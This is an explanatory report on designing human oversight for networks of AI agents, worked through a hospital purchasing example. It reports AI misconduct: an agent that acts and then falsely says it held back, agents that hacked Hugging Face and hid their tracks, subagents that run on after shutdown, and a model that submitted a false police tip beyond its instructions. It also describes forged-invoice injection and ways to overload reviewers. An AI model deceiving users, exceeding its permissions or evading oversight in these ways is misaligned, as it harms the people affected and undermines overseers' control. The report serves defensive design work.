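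How often an agent asks also depends on the product around the model. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents firmer instructions about asking and an extra tool for it. Codex's success rate rose from 7% to 53%, while Claude Code's rose from 3% to 15%. Codex responded strongly to a warning that it would fail if it didn't ask. Claude Code improved more when the instructions barred it from inferring answers from existing code. Someone who edits an agent's instructions can therefore multiply reviewers' workload, or keep requests they need to see from reaching them, without changing any official threshold.

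### Stopping before the damage

Requesting a missing detail is easier than recognising that an action shouldn't happen at all. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the second ability with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. A model gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

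The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act and 59.1% of those in which they should stop. They did worst when evidence conflicted, for example when a file's label gave one year and the official register another. In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the warning sign.

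The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved such an action, compared with 61.8% of those that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In about one in ten runs where it should have left the data alone, GPT-5.1 acted and then told the user it had held back.

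Better models have come out since, and the gains on HiL-Bench suggest that some of these numbers are out of date. Even so, a hospital has little reason to rely on an agent's judgment of risk to decide which payments need approval when ordinary software can read the amount and compare the account number with the old one. The agent's questions are most useful for problems that fixed rules can't anticipate, such as an instruction that two wards would interpret differently.

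A good question can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, reason that an answer can't undo work that already depends on a wrong assumption. If C(t) is the share of such work at time t, then

value of asking at t ≤ value of asking at the start × (1 − C(t))

If 60% of the work so far rests on the wrong assumption, asking now is at most 40% as useful as asking at the start. To measure how this usefulness declines, researchers removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at set points while agents worked. In one group of tasks, agents that learned the true goal after 10% of the work succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. The success rate fell to 50% when agents learned the goal after 30% of the work, and by 70% the information made no difference. Details about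 inputs, such as which data to use, stayed useful until about halfway. Some of these groups held only a handful of tasks, so the figures are rough.

When agents chose for themselves when to ask, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If "restock" could mean one week of supplies or two, the hospital's planning agent should ask before it sends the first order, even if that order is cheap, because hundreds more will depend on the answer.

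### Reviewers who tire

The calculations so far treat r as fixed, but reliability changes as people work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly clear, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Fatigue here led to more false alarms, which raise f in the escalation rule, so it doesn't always show up as careless approval.

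Some systems that learn when to defer to a person also account for changes in that person's reliability. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model a person whose accuracy rises during a warm-up period and then falls with fatigue, in one example from 90% to 100% and then towards 70%. Their software counts the cases it has already sent to the person, keeps the total within set limits, and handles more of the hard cases itself when the person is tired. Mou and colleagues estimate a person's current reliability from recent results. Both methods beat versions that assumed the person's reliability was constant, but both teams tested them on simulated people. Mou and colleagues' method also needs prompt feedback on whether each decision was right.

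Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea to agents asking for approval. In this model, a reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests has reliability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of requests they can handle before they start to tire. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

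Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which he had labelled dangerous. A language model, helped by fixed rules, gave each action a risk score, and software escalated those scoring above a threshold to a reviewer. Dangerous actions go through without review if the threshold is high, but if it is low, the reviewer tires from checking so many actions and approves dangerous ones.

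| Capacity (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, with a capacity of 25, escalating everything let through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, while the best policy, which escalated fewer actions, let through about 35.

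Turan's reviewer is simulated, and Turan chose how fatigue affects it instead of fitting the effect to real people. The disadvantage of escalating everything follows from that choice. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, which no study of real approvals supports. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. The simulated reviewer also never recovers during a break. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, compared with one in 200 in the hospital, and Turan deliberately included many hard cases. Three AI reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, so another person's labels would have changed the numbers.

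The order of the requests also matters. In this model, harmless requests do damage by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer took the riskiest requests first, adding harmless ones at the end would take time but wouldn't make the reviewer more likely to miss a dangerous one. The reviewer can do this with a batch of orders that can wait until the afternoon, but not with a payment due in two minutes.

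Under the model, the escalation rule should also count the losses a review causes on later requests. Once the reviewer is past capacity, each request lowers r by 0.02 for every later one, until r reaches its floor. Suppose the American company's reviewer has 30 requests still to come, each with an average loss of $10 at stake. One extra review now would increase the loss on those requests by 0.02 × 30 × $10 = $6. Adding the $5 cost of the review itself brings the total to $11, so a review that prevents a $9 loss isn't worth having. Someone who wants a harmful action approved can also exploit this effect by deliberately overloading the reviewers.

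### How long the answer takes

Even tireless reviewers have a limit. The hospital's two reviewers, at two minutes a case, can handle 60 cases an hour, but they can't promptly answer 60 an hour. Requests arrive in clusters and some take longer than others, so a queue forms well before the reviewers are fully busy. A standard formula treats the two as a single reviewer who handles μ = 60 cases an hour, while λ cases an hour arrive at random:

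average time to an answer = 1 / (μ − λ) hours

| Cases arriving per hour | Average time to an answer | Average number of cases pending |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 54 | 10 minutes | 9 |
| 57 | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 59 | 1 hour | 59 |

At 60 an hour the queue never settles. (Treating the reviewers as two separate people adds about half a minute to the times at 54 and 59.)

Near the limit, one more case an hour delays all the others. Going from 54 to 55 cases an hour raises the average number pending from 9 to 11, but going from 58 to 59 raises it from 29 to 59. If each hour of delay costs the hospital one euro per order, the increase from 58 to 59 adds 30 euros an hour in delay costs, compared with one euro in wages for the two-minute check.

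A hospital with two reviewers has to rank actions by how much loss a review would prevent and escalate perhaps the top 54 of every 1,000, even when p·L·r exceeds the price of a review for some of the rest. The right threshold therefore depends on what else needs review that hour, so an order worth checking on a quiet night may not be worth escalating on a busy Monday morning.

Reviewers can also shorten the queue by hurrying. If they spend one minute on each case instead of two, they can handle 120 an hour, and the average wait when 59 cases arrive an hour drops from an hour to about a minute. But a proper check still takes two minutes, so the shorter wait would come from incomplete checks.

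## How does a decision reach the right person through a chain of agents?

A careful two-minute check helps only if the request reaches someone who can answer it. Suppose the hospital's payment agent is about to pay 18,000 euros for surgical gloves when software finds that the account number on the invoice differs from the one on file. The supplier may have changed banks, or a thief may have altered the invoice. The buying agent placed the order but can't tell which happened. A clerk in the finance office could find out by phoning the supplier on a number the hospital already had.

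There is no settled way to get the question to that clerk. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the pieces for escalating from an agent to a person exist, but there is no common protocol. One piece is in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. It lets a tool's server request structured input from the user during a task, and the user can accept, reject or cancel. But in a chain, the payment agent's "user" is the buying agent, so the request would go to that agent rather than to a person.

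### From the pause to the answer

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud service, covers most of the path from an agent to a human reviewer, starting with what triggers a review. The final risk rating for the payment should come from fixed rules, such as a comparison of account numbers, rather than from a language model that has read the invoice. A forged invoice could contain text that causes the model to rate the payment as safe.

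Next, the payment has to wait. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes defining escalation as a suspension, in which software stops the agent, registers the request with a named authority and lets the agent continue only after that authority responds. Luo and Leon-Garcia make the checkpoint a separate part of the network, alongside the agents and their tools, so the pause doesn't depend on the payment agent stopping itself.

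A paused agent can look like a broken one. Tomašev and colleagues list unresponsiveness as one reason to give an agent's task to another. If the buying agent gets no reply for ten minutes and passes the invoice to a second payment agent, that agent might pay while the clerk is still on the phone. The hospital should therefore put the hold on the invoice inside the payment system, where it applies to every agent. One AWS service similarly ends an agent's session after 15 minutes if waiting for a reviewer keeps the agent from answering status checks, so AWS tells developers to run the wait in the background.

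The request then needs a recipient with both the knowledge and the authority to answer. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, sends every review request to the human principal and doesn't let an agent approve a request from its own subagent. This is simple when one person owns all the agents, but a hospital group has to draw up a list that sends changed bank accounts to finance and substitute drugs to a pharmacist. The list should name roles instead of individuals, because individuals go on leave.

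An approval from the wrong person can be worse than no answer, because it looks like permission. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research, treats whether an approval is valid for a given principal as a separate question. It reports cases in which an invalid authorisation could still lead to an action that was supposed to have safeguards. Convenient channels make it easier for the wrong person to approve something. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Salesforce has connected NVIDIA's OpenShell, which confines what agents can reach, to the workplace chat service Slack. A team member can approve in the chat an agent's request for more permissions, and the approval changes what the agent can reach. If any member of a hospital team could approve such requests, the first to reply might be someone with no experience of checking bank accounts.

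The time limit has to fit the queue. In the simple queue model used earlier, the chance that a request gets no answer within a time t is

e^(−t / average time to an answer)

With 54 cases an hour, the hospital's two reviewers would answer requests in ten minutes on average, and about 5% would still be pending at the half-hour limit. With 57 cases an hour, the average would rise to 20 minutes and 22% would miss the limit, even if the reviewers ignored none of them. A backup reviewer with a separate queue and the same workload would cut the 5% to about 0.25%. A backup who works from the same queue would add nothing, and one who is off on the same public holidays would add little. AWS suggests notifying a second reviewer, then management, before falling back on a safe default.

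When the clerk answers, the software should record who answered, when they received the request, when they replied and what they decided. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another proposal, would have a named approver sign the exact action with a digital key that only they hold. Each signature would work only once and only for that action, so if the clerk approved a payment of 18,000 euros to one account, an agent couldn't use that approval to pay twice or to pay a different account. The receipt would prove that the clerk approved the payment, but not that they phoned the supplier first.

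Before an agent resumes work, it needs to check that its authority still holds. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 and days later corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only when the negotiation began, so it closes a deal above the new limit. They recommend a fresh check at every privileged action, especially after a delay.

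The other agents must learn the answer too. In a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list. People repeatedly told them it didn't exist, but the file remained in their shared storage as apparent proof that it did. If the hospital's clerk discovers a forged invoice, the clerk has to reply "no" to the payment agent, and somebody also has to mark the invoice as forged in the records that all the agents consult.

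### What a request should contain

The clerk could approve or reject the payment after seeing only the amount, but would have little basis for the decision. A useful request might look like this:

| Part of the request | In this case | How it helps the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay 18,000 euros to a new account, shown beside the old one | The mismatch is visible at once |
| Original instruction | The director told the planning agent to keep two weeks of supplies | No person asked for this payment or this account |
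| Who delegated what | The planning agent requested gloves; the buying agent chose the supplier and passed on the invoice | The clerk knows where to look for the source of the new number |
| Alternatives | Pay the old account, wait for confirmation or reject the invoice | The clerk has more choices than yes or no |
| Effects | The bank may be unable to recover the money; paying late costs 200 euros | The clerk can see which mistake is worse |
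| Deadline and default | Without an answer by 4:30, the payment stays on hold | The clerk knows what silence will do |

*AESP* attaches to the request an ordered list of agents, from the one making the request up to the person. Reid and colleagues recommend that every handoff between agents include a readable summary with the objective, the sender, the receiver, the delegated task and the relevant context. If the agents write these summaries as they work, software can later assemble the request from them, so the payment agent doesn't have to reconstruct a history it never saw.

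An experiment by Hossain and colleagues showed that more context helps people refuse unsafe actions but takes longer to read. AWS recommends highlighting the main factors and storing the full record separately, where the reviewer can open it. For the clerk, the two account numbers belong at the top, and the planning agent's stock calculations can stay in storage.

Who writes the request also matters. An agent deceived by a forged invoice may repeat the false claim that the supplier changed banks. Software can copy the account numbers and the director's instruction into the request directly from the records, and label the agent's explanation as such. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a stricter approach, in which the AI model that reviews actions sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's commentary, so the agent can't talk it into a bad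 decision. A human reviewer probably needs some commentary to understand an unfamiliar order, but can read the facts first.

Sometimes the person reviewing an action needs to correct it. One of Amazon's services returns the proposed action to the surrounding application, which can change the details before carrying it out. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposes a protocol in which people confirm agents' actions and can supply information that the agent never sees. For example, a clerk could enter the correct account number without revealing it to an agent that might leak it. The draft was last revised in October 2025 and has since expired. Sato (2026) has a related draft in progress, so developers don't yet have a common format for these requests.

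### When nobody answers

Sooner or later a time limit will pass without an answer, and the software must do something. If p is the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss if it is, and D the cost of refusing an action that was harmless, refusing is cheaper when

p·L > (1 − p)·D

Suppose p is 10% for the payment to the new account. Proceeding would cost 1,800 euros on average, while refusing would cost 180 euros, because there is a 90% chance that the invoice is genuine and would incur the 200-euro late fee. The payment should therefore stay on hold.

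Suppose the buying agent is about to order saline at a slightly unusual price. There is a 5% chance that the order is a mistake, which would cost 100 euros because the supplier accepts returns. Refusing a good order would mean paying 300 euros for an emergency courier. Proceeding costs 5 euros on average and refusing costs 285, so the order should go ahead if nobody answers. Asking is still worthwhile, because a two-minute check costs about one euro, less than the average loss from proceeding without one.

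| Default | When it is right | Hospital example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The harm would be large or permanent, and waiting is cheap | A payment to a new account | A ward runs out while an order waits |
| Proceed | Staff can undo the action, and delay costs more than a mistake | Saline at a slightly high price | Silence counts as approval |
| Take a safe partial step | Both refusing and proceeding could do serious harm | Order 40 of 400 requested boxes of dialysis filters now and hold the rest | Many small steps add up to the full amount |

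AWS says the safe default when a request goes unanswered is typically to block it. This suits most payments, but blocking is safe only when doing nothing is harmless. A hospital with two days of dialysis filters left can't refuse an oversized order of 400 boxes outright. It can buy 40 boxes to get through the week and leave the other 360 for a person to decide. The software then has to count partial orders together, or the buying agent could obtain all 400 boxes through ten unanswered requests.

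If an action proceeds by default when no reviewer answers in time, reviewers can only veto it before the deadline. Anyone who can keep them busy until then can get the action through. The person who sets the rules should therefore choose the default for each kind of action in advance. An agent that could choose its own default, or shorten the time limit, could in effect approve its own requests by sending them when no reviewer is available.

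Stopping can also leave work unfinished. When Claude Code's auto mode runs without a user interface and reaches its limit on blocked actions, it has nobody to ask, so it ends the run. Tomašev and colleagues would let software reassign a failed task if its effects are reversible, but require termination or escalation to a human if the task is critical and irreversible. But if the hospital's software ends a run after the payment agent has paid a supplier but before it has marked the invoice as paid, the next run may pay again.

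### How authority gets lost

The purchasing director told the planning agent to keep two weeks of supplies on every ward. The planning agent told the buying agent to get gloves by Friday, and the buying agent told the payment agent to pay an invoice that day. The payment agent received a short, clear order, with no sign that the director had never heard of the invoice.

Anthropic describes this problem in Claude Code. The orchestrator's instruction to a subagent appears where a user's message would normally be, so the task would look fully authorised to a model that checks the subagent's actions against the user's wishes.

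Credentials can have the same gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it the transitive delegation problem. Each agent may shorten or change the task, and the last one may use a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the person it acts for. The hospital's bank could correctly confirm that the payment agent is genuine without knowing whether anyone wanted the payment.

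An agent can also use another agent's permissions to get around its limits, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. For example, the buying agent can't send money itself but can ask the payment agent to send it. Reid and colleagues note that language models are generally not trained to question the authority behind an instruction. They propose checking each privileged action against the principal's current authority and never accepting another agent's message as proof of permission.

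Under common law, a human agent may not delegate authority without the principal's express or implied consent, except for routine acts that need no judgment. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes obtaining that consent in advance, in a written instrument that states whether an AI agent may delegate and how far. Each subagent would get a credential limited by its delegator's. *AESP* is stricter. It requires the person to sign a certificate and policy for every new subagent, and limits chains to five levels by default. A subagent's spending limit also comes out of its parent's remaining budget. If the planning agent has 50,000 euros and reserves 20,000 for the buying agent, it has 30,000 left, so adding agents doesn't increase the total they can spend. The budget would still allow the buying agent to pay 18,000 euros to a thief.

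Product settings can weaken a limit too. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which isn't Anthropic's documentation, auto mode in a parent agent overrides a subagent's permission setting. A subagent that a developer has told to ask before acting may therefore act without asking. The handbook suggests restricting the subagent's tools, since it can't edit files without an editing tool.

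### Checks at the handoff

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering account describes two checks for each subagent in auto mode. When the main agent delegates a task, the reviewing model examines it before the subagent starts. At that point the model can still detect that the main agent, not the user, chose the task, and it can block the delegation. The same review process also covers the subagent's actions while it works.

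When the subagent finishes, the model reviews the subagent's full history of actions, because the subagent may have read a malicious instruction. If something looks wrong, the software adds a security warning to the results and passes both to the main agent. It does not discard the results or undo any action. In the hospital, the check at delegation could stop the buying agent from handing over a suspicious payment. The check on return would warn the buying agent after the money had gone, and a person might never see the warning. Anthropic reports error rates for the reviewing model, but not for either check separately.

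Tomašev and colleagues propose signed reports for longer chains. The buying agent would monitor the payment agent, summarise its work, sign the summary and send it to the planning agent. The planning agent would check that the buying agent was monitoring properly, perhaps by relying on a third party's certificate, rather than watch the payment agent directly. When the work is complete, the signed reports from every level would go up the chain with the result.

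A signature shows who made a report and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the report is true. If the buying agent fails to notice the changed account number, it will sign a report that the payment went well, and the planning agent will sign a report based on that one. The director then receives two valid signatures, but only one agent looked at the payment. Adding levels makes the chain of reports longer without adding a second check of the account number.

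### Filtered questions and a direct line

Suppose the payment agent can't reach the clerk directly and has to send its question through the buying agent. It writes, "The account on this invoice doesn't match our records. Has the supplier confirmed the change?" The buying agent tells the clerk, "Payment for an urgent glove order is awaiting approval." Both messages are accurate, but the second omits the mismatch that would lead most people to call the supplier.

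The buying agent can do this without being malicious. It might drop the detail to keep the message short, or answer the question itself because the order is late. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) studies how tasks change as agents pass them down a chain. In its set-up, an agent under pressure to finish can pass on a task unchanged or alter it, for example by leaving out sensitive context, and the next agent sees only the resulting text. A question passed up the chain can also be altered without the recipient seeing the original.

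Agents often lose information even without such pressure. Reid and colleagues cite research in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, including withheld information and failure to ask for clarification. In their example, a chatbot passes on a travel request without the departure city, so the booking agent guesses and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with a required field for the airport would have made it obvious that this information was missing. A form would also help with the glove payment, since an agent can't easily paraphrase two account numbers in separate boxes.

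Small losses add up over long chains. If each agent passes on 95% of questions intact, about 90% remain intact after two agents and 77% after five. The payment agent's question would pass through only one or two agents, but it casts doubt on those agents' own work.

With a direct line, software sends the payment agent's question straight to the clerk and gives the other agents a copy. *AESP* works this way. However, this bypasses intermediate agents, which can be useful. If a supplier really has changed banks, 30 invoices may produce 30 identical questions, and the buying agent could combine them or attach the supplier's letter. A sensible compromise would let agents group requests and add notes, but not delete, reword or answer any request that the rules reserve for a person. The clerk would see the original question above the buying agent's note.

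Tomašev and colleagues worry that in long chains each agent may comply with any instruction that breaks no obvious rule. They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask for human verification. They also suggest fixed points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal to renew its authority. The second option ensures that the human principal is consulted even if every agent below is confident.

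Someone also has to make sure that all these paths connect. Bengio and colleagues, in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, give this job to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that assigns and coordinates the agents' work. The operator should maintain coherent oversight across the chain, including when agents delegate to subagents. In the hospital example, the operator would be the hospital group even if it bought the three agents from three vendors, because a vendor can supply a working approval button but only the hospital knows which clerk should receive the request.

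### Across organisations

The supplier's agent works for another company, so the question about the account now has two parts. The hospital's clerk decides whether to pay, but only the supplier's finance staff can confirm whether the account is theirs. If both companies trade through a marketplace, the marketplace may run the orchestration layer between them. Under Bengio and colleagues' principle, it would have to keep the path between the two reviewers open, but it would have no right to approve the hospital's payments.

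The path to the right person must not depend entirely on the agents. If a thief has taken over the supplier's agent, that agent will confirm the new account when asked. When the two companies sign their contract, they should exchange the names or roles of human contacts, with telephone numbers and expected response times.

They should also agree on vocabulary. "Authorised" might mean either that the hospital has accepted an order or that it has approved the payment. Reid and colleagues recommend shared definitions of such words, and that both agents restate the terms of a deal to each other before committing to it. A reviewer then has a single statement to read, and software can detect a disagreement before either side acts.

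The clerk's full request would reveal too much to the supplier, including stock levels, internal instructions and perhaps the names of patients waiting for supplies. The supplier's staff need only the invoice number, the two account numbers (partly masked) and the question. An agent told to keep the rest private may still leak it. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which models summarising meetings for several parties leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases, despite explicit privacy instructions. They suggest that agents work with placeholders, while separate software fills in only the details that the recipient may see.

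Secrecy also limits what the hospital can learn. The supplier may use a subcontractor's agent to issue invoices and not want its customers to know. Tomašev and colleagues rely on signed reports instead of direct monitoring partly because an agent may not want to reveal its suppliers to its client. The hospital would then have to trust the supplier's report about an agent it can't see or question.

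Each company keeps its own record, so after a theft each may have a log in which its own agent appears to have done nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues propose that each participant sign the records of its agents' actions, and that a shared identity system and a log that reveals tampering join these records. A signature commits a company to its version of events but does not prove that version true. *EP Authorization Receipts* would add a record of the human decision that outsiders can check without relying on the hospital's logs. The supplier could use it to verify that a named hospital employee had approved the payment to that exact account.

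All of this takes time, and once the money has left, the hospital can't retrieve it on its own. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest clearance periods, which delay the point at which a transaction becomes final. With a 24-hour period, a clerk who missed the request on Tuesday afternoon could still stop the payment on Wednesday morning. The supplier would have to wait a day longer, so it may want a higher price or refuse to ship until the payment clears.

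## What does it take for a person to be able to override the network?

A clerk who spots a forged invoice can stop the payment only if the clerk has the right to cancel the transfer and the bank will act on the cancellation. The clerk needs a separate power to prevent the payment agent from paying the next forged invoice, and another to recover money it has already sent.

### Seven powers

Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, roll back actions that aren't yet final, or force a return to manual work. Without it, they warn, people can approve actions but can't meaningfully intervene. A hospital would probably divide this authority among several people, along with the powers to edit an order and to change the rules:

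| Power | Who might hold it | What wrong use costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | The reviewer who receives the request | A good order arrives late |
| Edit one action | A reviewer who knows the subject, such as a pharmacist | The reviewer's own mistake goes out as an approved order |
| Pause one agent | Any trained member of staff | Work piles up until someone lifts the pause |
| Revoke an agent's permissions | The IT security team | Tasks break off halfway, and restoring access takes time |
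| Reverse a finished action | The department that owns the money or the record | Staff undo a sound order and pay return fees |
| Stop the whole network | A duty manager | Every ward's orders wait, including urgent ones |
| Change the rules | The purchasing director, with a second signature | The mistake repeats in every later order |

The hospital can give many people the power to refuse an order, but should give only a few the power to change the rules. A wrong refusal affects one order, and the ward that wanted the goods will complain. If the director types one zero too many and raises the limit for unreviewed payments from 10,000 to 100,000 euros, nobody complains, because the payments go through. The hospital also shouldn't give both powers to one reviewer, who could then raise the limit above which invoices need review.

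Pausing an agent leaves its permissions in place, so a thief who has copied its credentials can go on using them. Revoking removes those permissions, though the two actions may look alike on a dashboard.

### A stop button without information

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. Suppose a reviewer on the night shift has a button that stops the hospital's network, but the screen shows only that the agents are running:

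| Condition | What it requires | Does the night reviewer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | Yes, if the button works |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it | No |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Yes, while awake and attentive |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests | Presumably |

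A reviewer with no information about which actions are harmful can only press the stop button at random. If each press halts the network for ten minutes, it delays about 167 actions, of which fewer than one on average is harmful. Any harmful action among them is still in the queue when the network restarts, so the press only delays it.

Even a well-informed person can't override the network without controls that work. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. A form for requesting a pause would also be a pseudo-option if nobody read the requests. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a crash. Overseers with a pseudo-option may likewise come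 to feel that the outcome has little to do with them.

A reviewer who has an override button and the relevant facts can still fail because of poor self-control or bad or conflicting intentions. As an example of failed self-control, Sterz and colleagues describe a job watching autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Intentions are harder for a designer to influence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad or conflicting intentions from overseeing badly, though it suggests that more satisfying work could help.

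The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and whether a person meets them depends largely on how much knowledge or power counts as enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave this open because the threshold varies by system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that staff can disregard its advice.

The definition is also hard to apply to a network because it describes a single person. In the hospital, the storeroom clerk may know that 400 boxes are a mistake while the duty manager has the button, so neither meets all four conditions. If the clerk needs five minutes to reach the manager by phone, the agents take another 83 actions in that time. The hospital could shorten that delay by letting the clerk pause the buying agent directly.

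### Why a network keeps running after the order

Stopping the planning agent may not stop the agents it has started. Reid and colleagues describe a supervisor agent that has been shut down while its subagents keep running without monitoring or control. Their main remedy is recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator passes any stop order it receives to every agent below it. This fails if the orchestrator has crashed or has lost track of an agent, so they also recommend a time limit after which any orphaned agent shuts itself down, and a cap on how many subagents can run at once.

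To stop a large group of agents one at a time, a person would need a complete list of them, which is hard to compile if the agents have been hiding what they did. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and at times tried to cover their tracks.

Permissions can also outlast the order to stop. Suppose the hospital's agents receive permissions that last 15 minutes, and the bank and other systems don't check them again during that time. Then

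actions after the order = actions per hour × hours until the last permission expires

which is 1,000 × 0.25 = 250 if the agents had just renewed their permissions. At the network's usual rate, one or two of the 250 would be harmful. But people seldom stop a network that is behaving as usual, and if a thief controls the payment agent, the number could be far higher.

Permissions that last one minute would reduce the 250 to about 17. Checking a central register before each action would leave only the actions already under way. Both methods make the agents depend on a service that has to be available all day, and if it fails, the hospital's purchasing stops.

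People also need time to notice a problem and act on it. If the hospital takes an hour to notice and ten minutes to reach the manager, and the agents' permissions then last another 15 minutes, about 1,417 actions go through. Revoking the permissions instantly would prevent only 250 of them. A hospital could measure its own delay in a drill by ordering a stop while the agents handle harmless test orders and counting how many orders still go through.

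Some actions, such as sending an external email or deleting a database, may be impossible to undo, so Tomašev and colleagues want stricter checks before an agent takes them.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is software that slows or halts agents automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, so the response doesn't have to wait for a person to notice the problem. Reid and colleagues recommend graduated responses, from limiting the rate of actions to pausing the whole system. The hospital might slow its payment agent once transfers to new accounts reach 20,000 euros in an hour, and halt it at 50,000.

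Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a circuit breaker that the company uses in its own tests. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into types, checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, the software blocks that action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

False alarms limit how sensitive a breaker can be. If one harmless action in 1,000 set it off, the hospital's network would halt about once an hour, and staff would soon learn to restart it without checking why it had stopped. A breaker triggered by hourly totals is less likely to cause this than one triggered by single actions, but it lets some harm through before the total reaches the limit. Reid and colleagues also recommend keeping the triggers for breakers on shared resources secret from participants, so that agents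 can't learn to stay just below them. The staff who decide whether to restart would still need to know the triggers.

### Revoking permissions down the chain

The hospital can revoke permissions along a delegation chain only if it has recorded which permission came from which. When the security team revokes the planning agent's permission, software should find every permission that derives from it and cancel those too. The bank and the stock system then have to reject the cancelled permissions, and somebody has to confirm that no agent is still acting.

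If the payment agent also pays salaries on behalf of the personnel department, cancelling all its permissions because of a forged glove invoice would leave nurses unpaid, so the team should cancel only the permissions that came through the buying agent. But if the thief has taken over the payment agent itself, the team needs to cancel all its permissions and pay salaries by hand.

The hospital can only refuse messages from the supplier's agent and ask the supplier to stop it. Regulators are even less able to step in. Gardhouse and colleagues find that existing arrangements don't give regulators suitable tools to intervene in agents' actions.

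### Undoing what agents have done

Staff can sometimes roll back an action within a single system by restoring an earlier copy of the data. If the action has had effects outside that system, they usually need a compensating action, a new action that offsets the first, such as returning goods or emailing a correction. Compensation is rarely complete, because a supplier may charge for returns and a correction doesn't make people forget the original email.

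Staff may have to correct a mistake in a particular order. Suppose the buying agent ordered 400 boxes of gloves instead of 40, and all 400 have arrived. Staff arrange to return 360 and lower the stock record to match. If the planning agent's target is still 400, it will detect a shortage and order 360 more. Staff therefore need to keep the planning agent paused until they have corrected both the record and the target.

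An agent that receives a stop order shouldn't undo completed steps on its own, because it could reverse sound work along with the mistakes or destroy evidence of what happened. Microsoft has written a test for this, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). A model passes if it stops a file transfer without reversing the steps it has finished.

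An agent is in a safe stopping state when it can halt without leaving dangerous half-finished work. The payment agent might reach this state by completing and recording the current payment, or by cancelling it before the money leaves. It should have only a short time to do so, since "finish what you are doing" could otherwise justify another hour of work. If a thief controls the agent, the hospital should cut its access immediately and sort out the unfinished payments by hand.

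The hospital as a whole must also be able to run safely while the network is stopped. A ward with two weeks of gloves can manage for a day without the network, but a ward with two days of dialysis filters needs someone who can order more by phone. That person needs an up-to-date list of suppliers and the authority to spend money.

### Stops that came late or failed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. The tip said the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the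 page described no suspect.

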